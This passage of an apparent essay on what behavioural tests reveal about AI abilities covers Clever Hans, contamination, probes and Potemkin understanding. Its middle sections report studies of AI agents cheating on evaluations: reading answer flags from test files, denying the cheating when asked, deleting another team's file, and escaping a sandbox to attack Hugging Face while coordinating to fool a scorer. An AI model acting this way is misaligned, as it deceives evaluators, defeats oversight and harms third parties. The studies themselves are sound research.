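For real computers the limit exists but is too large to help. Just 300 bits of memory allow 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰, and an experiment that long would never finish. An adding program that is right about every sum except one secret pair of twenty-digit numbers would pass any exam anyone is likely to set. Shieber's limit on storage was more useful because he used it against one rival explanation, Block's table of whole conversations. An examiner judging the second premise in practice has to know which rival explanations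 are likely for the system being tested, and language models have several that a clock or a rat does not.

### Training on the signs themselves

One rival explanation is imitation. Because a language model learned the signs of pain from people, it would probably describe pain convincingly whether or not it felt any, so the description has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the *gaming problem*. It arises whenever the training material contains the signs an examiner is looking for, even if the model has no intention to deceive. They raised it about sentience, but it also applies to what models say about their own states and to signs of reasoning or of a human-like mind.

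Centaur, for example, is the language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. It became good at predicting what participants would choose, and its makers proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* argues that a close match with human choices is unsurprising because the model was trained to produce one. The paper uses the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring from this match that the model works as people do.

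LAPITHS also tested how easily a system could achieve the same match by other means. It used the two-step task, which psychologists use to separate habit from planning. A person makes a first choice that usually, but not always, leads to a particular one of two further choices, then makes a second choice that may bring a reward. When the first choice leads to the less likely second stage and the person gets a reward there, someone acting from habit tends to repeat the first choice, while someone who is planning tends to switch to the option that more often leads to that stage. Other language models, which had no special training on this task and received only a description of its structure, matched human choices about as well as Centaur did. Some of the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Models without the special training also closely matched recordings of human brain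 activity.

In terms of Bayes' rule, this experiment estimates the probability of passing without the supposed ability, which benchmark scores leave out. The estimate depends on the comparison systems lacking that ability. LAPITHS classes them as non-cognitive on theoretical grounds, using a grid that scores a system on how closely its structure resembles a mind's, how general it is and how well its performance matches that of humans. Someone who thinks ordinary language models may share some human ways of thinking could reject that classification. The result still counts against the narrower claim that the close match shows something special about Centaur, because models without its training match nearly as well.

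### Answers that reach the model

A score also loses its value as evidence when the model has already seen the answers. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce fixes from SWE-bench Verified. This is a case of *contamination*, the presence of test material in training data. OpenAI did not count how many passes depended on it, but counts exist for a closely related problem, in which the model finds the answers during the test.

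*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 leading models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The researchers audited each of the 1,518 attempts. To prove that it has broken into a system, a model must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from files belonging to the test software. All but one of the models cheated, and cheating inflated some scores as much as fivefold. An earlier audit, the Meerkat study, found cheating in only 3.4% of successful attempts, compared with 37.1% here.

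These figures are enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. The model did not solve the exercise honestly in 73.9% of attempts, and it passed anyway in 15.4% of all attempts, so the chance of a pass without an honest solution was 15.4/73.9, or about 21%. An honest solution always passes, so the ratio is about 4.8. Learning only that a model had passed should have raised someone's confidence that it had solved the exercise honestly from 26% to 63%. A pass was still evidence, but much weaker than a reader of the scores would have supposed. The calculation concerns the model's performance on each attempt. A model that looked up a solution might have been able to find one unaided, so cheating removes the evidence for a capability without showing that the capability is absent.

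Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. The researchers first told them to solve the exercises legitimately and not to search the internet for answers. They then added a list of forbidden methods and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to. The cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test software.

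### Agents that exploit the test

Looking up the answers is a form of *reward hacking*, which means passing a task's checks while defeating its purpose. It mainly affects agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software, which gives them many ways to interfere with a test. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in all its capability evaluations and warns that a model may seem to demonstrate a capability when it has exploited the task or its surroundings. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations to be cheating, according to its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*.

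In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the model cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios covered 11 software environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

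| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The individual figures are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its position relative to its neighbours means little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for a margin like that to explain. If an agent cheats in half its runs, a pass needs checking before it counts as evidence of skill.

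However, a cheating rate differs from the share of passes that are fake. Gray Swan also counts agents that do what was asked by unacceptable means. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. This did free up the space, so the agent showed poor judgement but a real ability to delete files. To correct a benchmark score, an evaluator needs to know how often cheating produced a pass on that benchmark, as in the Dreadnode study.

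How much cheating weakens a test result also depends on when agents cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds evidence that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier routes are closed. If so, cheating is especially common when an agent lacks the ability being tested. It then raises the chance of passing without the ability but hardly changes the chance of passing with it, so a pass is weaker evidence of the ability.

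Evaluators can discard fake passes only if they can find them, and asking the model is unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that when the UK institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can also be unreliable, and describes a benchmark with loopholes planted in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a dependable count of how often agents use the planted loopholes, but an agent may still find one that the designers did not know about.

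Cheating on a test can be evidence of an ability other than the one the test is meant to measure. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. A score obtained this way would not measure how well they could do the set exercises. But the escape was good evidence that they could break out of a computer system, since agents without that ability would have been very unlikely to do it.

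### Judges who are easily impressed

The judge may also be at fault, by crediting a program with understanding on slight evidence. Researchers call this the *ELIZA effect*, after Weizenbaum's 1966 imitation psychiatrist, whose stock questions so engaged his secretary. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) quotes the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who point out that people attribute meaning and even intelligence to artificial agents that they know to be artificial.

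In such a case, the examiner's evidence is the judge's verdict, which may be much weaker than the conversation itself. A program with no understanding might reveal this in one reply out of three. If the judge overlooks these replies or reads sense into them, the program gets the same verdict as a person would. The likelihood ratio of the verdict is then close to 1, even though a careful reader of the same transcript could have told the two apart. Unlike the gaming problem, this weakness can be fixed without changing the system or the questions, for example by deciding in advance what counts as a good answer.

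### Should evaluators discount behaviour altogether?

Rushing finds a rule in the work of several critics of AI and calls it the *overattribution heuristic*: tests of behaviour provide no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the ability is present or absent. For Bender and Koller, that reason would be "symbol grounding", a connection between a system's words and the things they refer to. For the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, it would be internal representations with the right kind of structure.

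Some versions of the policy are incoherent. A critic cannot hold that every failure counts against an ability while no success counts for it. If a failure would lower the probability that the model has the ability, a success must raise it, because the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average to the starting probability. In the first test in the earlier table, the model has a 91% chance of passing, which would raise the probability from 20% to about 21%, and a 9% chance of failing, which would lower it to 11%. The weighted average is 20%. A critic may therefore treat failures on a particular test as far more informative than successes, but cannot dismiss the successes entirely.

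Rushing gives the critics a more charitable reading, on which behaviour taken alone makes no difference either way but does count once someone knows whether the theoretical feature is present. Rushing then proves that this leads to an absurd result. Suppose the ability is understanding language, the feature is symbol grounding, and an examiner holds these opinions:

- If a system has grounding, it understands with probability 90% if it passes the test and 60% if it fails.
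- If it lacks grounding, the figures are 10% and 0%.
- With no information about grounding, the probability that it understands is 30%, whether it passes or fails.

Passing raises the figure both for systems with grounding and for systems without it, so the overall figure can stay at 30% only if passing also makes grounding less likely. With these numbers, the probability of grounding has to be 25% after a pass and 50% after a failure. Rushing gives the example of a rubbish bin. On this policy, its failure to answer our questions would make it more likely to have symbol grounding. Nobody believes that, and the critics themselves think that grounding helps to produce intelligent behaviour, so the behaviour must be some evidence of grounding.

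A more moderate critic may say that behaviour is only very weak evidence. Rushing argues that this position faces a dilemma. The gap between the probability after a pass and the probability after a failure equals the increase from a pass divided by the chance of failing. If the gap is tiny, a pass and a failure are nearly interchangeable as evidence, and the absurd result usually returns. If the gap is sizeable but the increase is tiny, the chance of failing must be very small. The critic would then have to expect nearly everything to answer questions and write poems, and Rushing objects that such behaviour is rare.

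The second half of this dilemma is less damaging than Rushing suggests. An evaluator is testing a language model trained on poems, and almost any such model will write one, even though poems are rare among the world's objects. In the earlier example, a pass raised the probability by about 0.9 percentage points and the chance of failing was 0.09, which gives a gap of about 10 points, and that result is not absurd. A particular kind of system's behaviour on a particular test can be weak evidence when there is a definite reason to think that systems without the ability would also pass. Rushing's argument does succeed against discounting all behaviour, including behaviour that nobody would expect from a system without the ability.

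Rushing proposes listing the ways the behaviour could have come about, and weighing each by how plausible it is and how strongly it predicts what happened. Rushing discusses METR's early tests of GPT-4, in which the model reportedly deceived a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that the testers had prompted the model heavily and guided it. If so, they deserve much of the credit for the plan, and the episode is weaker evidence that the model can deceive. Someone who discounted all behaviour would also have called the evidence weak, but without looking at the prompts, and would say the same if a later model deceived someone unaided.

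The proposal also requires theorists to accept that results can count against their theories. If a theory implies that a certain kind of network cannot generalise, and such a network does, the theory becomes less probable. Mitchell had urged AI researchers to work with cognitive scientists on better tests. Rushing agrees, and adds that the cognitive scientists should be prepared to change their theories in response to what AI systems do.

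Rushing quotes the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who thinks that neither successes nor failures reveal much about whether language models resemble human minds until researchers can describe what happens inside the models. Pavlick accepts that this is a higher standard than psychologists apply to people. On this view, someone who says that a model's processing is nothing like a human's needs evidence about the mechanism as much as someone who says that the two are alike.

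## What experiments on behaviour can reveal

The table program gets 10,000 sums right but fails on 100 + 1, which shows that it is not adding. The third premise of the argument for inspection is that no test an examiner could try would separate a real capability from an apparent one. Psychologists learned to distrust that premise from the case of the horse Clever Hans.

### The horse that seemed to do sums

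In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, was showing visitors a horse called Hans that answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Hans seemed to add, read, spell, give the day of the week for a date and pick out the wrong note in a chord. Experienced observers had looked for a secret signal without finding one. One professional trainer, who had been sure he would find a signal, admitted he was mistaken. Others attributed the horse's answers to smell, hypnosis or thought-waves from von Osten's brain.

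In his 1907 report *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explains why watching more performances would not have settled whether the horse Hans worked out his answers. If he did, he should have done equally well whether or not the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst therefore alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the sum.

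| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral on a card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

When von Osten held up a card showing an 8, the horse Hans tapped 8 if von Osten knew the number but 14 if he had not seen it. The two kinds of trial alternated, so the failures could not be put down to the horse being tired or upset.

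Pfungst next tested how the answer reached the horse. He fitted Hans with large blinders and ran 102 trials. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he could not. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort doesn't explain the difference. In the other 11 trials, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. With a smaller pair of blinders, 39 of 108 trials were doubtful in this way, and Hans got 72% of them right. Von Osten had been counting such trials as ones in which Hans could not see, which made sight seem unimportant.

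The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Von Osten did this without knowing it, and his movements were smaller than anyone else's.

Pfungst confirmed the explanation by giving the cue on purpose. He asked Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the 20th tap, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, kept still until the 14th tap, and got 14. When Pfungst stooped to write a note, Hans started tapping although nobody had asked him anything.

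The cue also explained details that admirers had taken as signs of intelligence. Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number because von Osten leaned further forward, not because Hans knew he had a long way to go. Pfungst could speed up the tapping at will by leaning further himself. When Hans made a mistake, he was often out by one, because the questioner had jerked his head slightly too late or too early.

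Pfungst found all this without examining the horse's brain. He did not learn how Hans's nervous system made the horse stop his foot at the sight of a moving head, but he did not need to know this to reject the claim that Hans could add. The questioner was a hidden helper who did the arithmetic, and Pfungst could watch and control the helper.

### Finding an input that separates the rivals

His method works on systems of any kind:

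1. List the mechanisms that could plausibly be producing the behaviour.
2. Work out what each of them would do with various inputs.
3. Find an input on which their predictions differ.
4. Try it, alongside a control trial that is the same in every other respect.

People tend to replace the third step with more data of the kind they already have. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example from physics in which this can never work. An object circles a fixed centre under either a law like gravity, where the pull weakens with the square of the distance, or a law like that of a spring, where the pull grows in proportion to the distance. In suitable units, both laws give an inward acceleration of 1 at distance 1, so an object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 will follow the same circle at the same speed for ever under either law. Even a perfect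 recording of a billion orbits has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which means it gives no evidence for one law over the other.

Now someone releases the object from rest at distance 2. Its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the gravity-like law and 2 under the spring-like law, so after 0.4 units of time it should be at distance 1.98 under the first and 1.84 under the second. If the instrument has a typical error of 0.1, an observer who starts with no preference and picks the closer prediction after one release will be wrong about a quarter of the time. Averaging ten releases cuts this to about 1.5%. Repeating the release helps because each one gives some information about which law holds, while watching another circuit gives none.

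Yuan and Liu also prove a general result for any known class of candidate laws that meets certain mathematical conditions. An experimenter can recover the true law to any accuracy if and only if, for every two different laws in the class, some permitted experiment gives different results. Recovery therefore depends on which experiments are permitted as well as on the system. For example, if nobody knows how sensitive the instrument is, a large motion seen through a weak sensor may give the same readings as a small motion seen through a strong one. Observing more of the motion will not distinguish the two unless the experimenter also points the sensor at an object whose position is already known.

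The third premise is therefore incomplete. Whether any behavioural test would distinguish two possibilities depends on which mechanisms are being considered and which inputs the examiner can use.

### Characteristic errors and limits

Two mechanisms that give the same right answers often fail in different ways. In *signature testing*, researchers in animal cognition look for the errors, limits and timings characteristic of a particular mechanism instead of just counting successes. One such signature is the extra time people took to compare drawings at wider angles in Shepard and Metzler's experiment. Hans's mistakes are another, because a horse that is waiting for a head to move is out by one, whereas a child who forgets to carry from the units is out by ten.

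*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recommends that AI researchers borrow from the study of animal behaviour, which has faced similar problems for decades. *CogArena* (2026) applies the idea by scoring AI agents on 39 signatures across ten tasks adapted from psychology experiments. The signatures must be chosen carefully. People who have just heard a list usually remember the last few items well, but a short distracting task before recall removes this advantage. *CogArena* includes a five-second distracting task in its recall test, so it does not score agents on remembering the end of the list.

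The benchmark also separates signatures of capacity from signatures of bias. A capacity signature is a pattern that an ideal solution to the task would also show. An agent without it is doing the task badly, but any competent method could produce it. A bias signature is a human habit that an ideal solution would not show, or a preference that an ideal solution neither requires nor rules out. Finding a bias signature in an animal is better evidence that it does the task the way people do, because competence alone would not produce the bias. An agent without the bias may still be able to do the task.

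Even a shared bias is weaker evidence in a language model than in an animal, because of the gaming problem. A signature is more informative if the model would not have learned it from its training text, but that is often hard to establish.

### Povinelli's problem

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli raised a more general difficulty in a dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what others can see. In 2000 Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello described experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one competed for two pieces of food. A barrier hid one piece from the dominant animal, and the low-ranking chimpanzees tended to go for that piece, perhaps because they understood that their rival could not see the food. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied that the low-ranking chimpanzees might simply be following a rule about behaviour, such as keeping away from food that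 a dominant animal has been facing.

A new experiment could rule out that rule, but Povinelli argues that another will take its place. A chimpanzee cannot observe another's mind, so even one that reasons about seeing has to start from visible facts, such as which way the other's head is pointing and what stands in between. For any hypothesis that the animal uses those facts to judge what its rival sees and then acts on that judgement, there is another that it acts on the facts directly, and moving the barrier changes both predictions in the same way.

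As a solution, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested giving the animal a relevant experience of its own, an idea that Povinelli and Vonk took up. The animal tries on two visors of different colours and discovers that it can see through only one. It then meets people wearing the visors. Since it has never watched anybody act while wearing either, it has had no chance to learn a rule about how wearers behave. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported in 2019 that, in a related experiment, great apes used their own experience of whether a barrier was see-through to anticipate where a person would search. A determined critic can still say that the apes had learned what it is possible to *do* behind such a barrier, and applied that to the person.

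This reply weakens the critic's case if the critic's hypothesis is too loose to predict the result. Suppose the hypothesis about seeing gave the result a probability of 0.9 in advance, while the critic's hypothesis would have fitted either outcome and gave each 0.5. The result then favours the first hypothesis by 1.8 to 1, and further independent results like it would strengthen the case. The critic can avoid this by stating the behavioural rule before the experiment, but the rule can then be tested. If it predicts the same outcome as the hypothesis about seeing in every experiment anyone can devise, behavioural evidence cannot settle the question, and the choice rests on other grounds, such as whether one judgement about seeing is a simpler explanation than a long list of separate rules.

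Similar doubts arise about AI. In a standard test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, a character puts something away and leaves, someone else moves it, and the question is where she will look when she returns. A model could answer correctly by working out what she believes or by recognising a famous kind of story. The two methods can give different answers if the story looks familiar but the character knows about the move. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models may still answer as though she were mistaken. In this case, the alternative to reasoning about beliefs was specific enough that changing the story could reveal it.

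The examiner's list may also leave out the rule that a system is using. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules that OpenAI's o3 and versions of Claude and Gemini stated for puzzles in which a solver must work out how one coloured grid turns into another. Of 914 rules, 686 were correct and matched what the puzzle's designers intended, 70 were wrong, and 158 (17%) were correct but did not express the idea that the puzzle was supposed to test. A score based only on the finished grids would not have revealed these unintended rules.

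### A network that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also covers much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network that had learned only to predict positions would arrive at anything like Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million sequences from simulated solar systems. On systems it had not met before, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions match the truth, and 1 is a perfect match.)

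The network could predict positions well either by computing forces or by merely continuing curves, so Vafa and colleagues gave it a new task on which the two should differ. They trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, showing it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system. A network that already relied on forces should have learned this quickly, but this one's predictions were poor.

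They then trained it to give the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used software to search for a formula that matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them wrong. In one, the force depended on the mass of one of the two bodies but not on the distance between them. As a control, they ran the same procedure on a simple program that received the true positions, velocities and masses. The search recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so the same data and search would have found the law in the original answers if they had followed it.

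The same study suggests why a good predictor might learn so little. Networks trained on transcripts of the board game Othello nearly always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network hadn't needed to distinguish between those boards to predict legal moves.

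They also ran a small test on three language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so a model that knew Newton's law from textbooks might have failed to see that it applied. All three models date from 2025, and the results don't show how later models would perform.

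The main result also has a competing explanation. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the result partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval a separate label. The network received no information about which intervals were next to each other, and it learned only a rough map of them. Without accurate distances, it could not have calculated a force that depends on distance.

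Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the actual coordinates, adding noise to the past positions so that the networks would learn to handle small errors. These networks predicted orbits well, but their methods depended on how many past positions they could use. The researchers examined them with *probes*, simple formulas fitted to estimate a quantity from a network's activations. In a network that used the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998. In one that used only the last two, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When probes were fitted to each network for the other's quantities, the R² was only about 0.9. The first network apparently predicted orbits from the shape of the ellipse, as Kepler did, and the second from the force, as Newton did. The first was more accurate at long range.

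A network that fails a test for Newton's law may therefore be using another orderly method rather than a collection of unrelated tricks. The experiment by Vafa and colleagues provided good evidence against one hypothesis but did not show what the network was doing instead. Pfungst had gone further by finding the cue and controlling it.

Probes were a convenient way to tell Liu's two kinds of network apart, but a well-chosen input might have worked as well. Suppose a collision knocks a planet onto a new orbit. A network that calculates forces should need only two positions after the collision to predict the planet's path, whereas one that fits a single ellipse to the last hundred positions would still be using points from the old orbit.

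### Defining a concept and using it

OpenAI's GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and correctly when asked. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme, and it correctly said so when asked about the result. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named such combinations after Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly hid the absence of real villages.

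Mancoridis and colleagues argue that short exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake. They define a *keystone* as a smallest set of questions that nobody who misunderstood the concept, in any of the ways that people do, would answer entirely correctly. If a language model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, it may pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong, so an exam written for people would be a valid test only of people.

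"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treated a correct definition of a concept as a sign of understanding, then tested whether models could use the concept. It covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The seven models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The "potemkin rate", which measures failure to use concepts that a model had defined correctly, was 0.55 for judging whether something is an example and 0.40 for both producing and editing examples.

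The first of these figures, 0.55, means that the models were wrong about 27% of the time. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no judgements right, so the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would correspond to guessing. According to the note on their table, they did not double the other two figures, so the models failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example.

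A more serious weakness is the assumption that people who can define a concept can also apply it. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that people who know a rule do not always apply it consistently. Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who can define these concepts go on to misuse them. They give examples of errors they think no such person would make. Some are persuasive, but examples can't show whether the human rate would be 5% or 25%. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct judgements as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. This answers the complaint that a definition alone is too easy, but a human comparison is still needed.

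Another part of the study depends much less on that comparison. It tests whether a model has an odd but settled idea of a concept or no settled idea at all. A model with a settled idea should agree with its own examples, however odd they are. Models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged what they had produced. With the doubling removed, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and the average model 11%. OpenAI's o3-mini did so only 1.5% of the time, so not all language models share this inconsistency.

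In a further test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time on average, and 33% for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. That is true only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding, but a model that understands what second cousins are could still miscount generations.

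Newer models have since replaced all of these. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested a more recent group on a related task. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a subtly false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping a few words. For instance, they removed "of a neural network" from one definition of "hyperparameter". The models had to say whether each version was correct.

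Most of the models caught the false definitions with high accuracy, but they also rejected many of the correct ones, sometimes inventing reasons for doing so. The test needed both kinds because a model that tends to find fault will do well on false definitions and badly on true ones. With false definitions alone, most of the models would have seemed to know the terms well. Claude Opus 4.6, the exception, was too lenient and often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway. The prompt asked whether each definition was "correct" without giving a standard, so some rejections may reflect a stricter idea of a good definition rather than ignorance of the term.

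### Where experiments run out

Experiments on behaviour can settle a claim about the process behind an answer when there are few plausible explanations, the examiner has stated them in advance, and they predict different behaviour on some input that can be tested. Pfungst's experiments with Hans met all three conditions. Either Hans worked out the answers or he got them from someone who knew, and these explanations predicted opposite results when the questioner didn't know the answer. In such a case the third premise is false, and the examiner doesn't need to study the internal process directly.

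Rival explanations are more likely to predict the same behaviour when they differ only in how a model's internal steps connect. Language models can often say what a character in a story believes but fail to use that belief when predicting what she will do. Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible explanations. The model may lack the ability to reason about beliefs, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may represent the belief internally without connecting it to its choice of action.

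Hints can help separate the first explanation from the second. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found that hints in the prompt and further training each closed part of the gap. The effect of the hints is better evidence that the model already had the ability, because further training may have taught it something new. But a hint that works might have either reminded the model to use the belief or supplied the missing link itself. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore think the decisive experiment would be to intervene on the mechanism. While a model plays Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own, researchers would alter its internal representation of what another player believes and see whether it chooses a different move.

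## What success on unsolved problems rules out

Pfungst exposed the horse Hans by asking questions that nobody present could answer. Nobody anywhere knows the answer to an unsolved research problem, so no questioner can give it away with a nod, and it can't have been in the training data, as the answers to some benchmarks were. In 2026 AI systems solved many such problems, including some that specialists had worked on for decades. Solving them is stronger evidence of a real ability than anything else AI systems have done.

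### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of these problems concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with a row of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The question is whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all. Researchers had found shortcuts, but the work still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that it always would. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that for some fixed number *c* greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2ᶜⁿ steps. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) cites Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis.

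On 16 October 2026 an internal model at Anthropic and another at OpenAI each found an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its model produced 14 million tokens (words or word fragments) with "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model to improve the presentation. The website hosting the paper labels the text as mainly AI-generated and the human understanding of it as "some parts". Novaknown reports that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

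Leaving aside smaller factors, both algorithms take at most this many steps, where *C* is a constant:

2 to the power of *C* × *n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*)

Under ETH, the exponent could never fall below a fixed fraction of *n*. This algorithm's exponent is a fraction of *n* that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With logarithms to base 2 and *C* set to 1, the fraction is 0.66 when *n* is 2 to the power of 100, 0.13 when *n* is 2 to the power of 10,000, and 0.02 when *n* is 2 to the power of a million. For any positive *c*, the algorithm therefore needs fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps once *n* is large enough.

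Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules. On Shieber's generous estimate, the whole universe could store fewer than 2⁶⁶⁵ bits, so nobody will ever be able to type in a puzzle on which the program does better than exhaustive search. The third premise of the argument for inspection, that no further test of behaviour would help, is therefore true of this program. People know that it contains a faster method only because they can read its steps and prove a theorem about them, but they cannot yet read the steps of the network that found it.

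### What the proof checker certifies

Both companies also published a proof in Lean, a language in which software can check that every step of an argument follows by fixed rules. A proof with a gap is rejected, however convincing it sounds. But a person still has to read the definitions, because Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. If somebody had mistakenly defined 3-SAT with two switches in each rule, Lean would have accepted a proof that a fast algorithm solves it, because that puzzle has long been known to be easy.

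OpenAI's Lean file proves a slightly slower running time than the one in its paper, with log log *n* squared, but this still refutes ETH. Anthropic relied on AI models to compare its Lean proof with the printed one. Since then a volunteer, Totó Busnello, has read both companies' formal statements by hand. Szeider found that OpenAI's correctly expresses the intended result for the slower running time. Both files measured time on a theoretical machine instead of an ordinary computer. Another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, reported machine checks that connect the two.

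Simpler proofs soon followed. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted an 18-page elementary proof, as Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

Lean's check therefore establishes the theorem but gives no evidence of how the model found the proof. Lean would accept the same file from a mathematician, a language model or a program that typed at random. Evidence about the process has to come from other facts, such as the length of the run, the help the model had and what people already knew.

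### Could the model have copied the answer?

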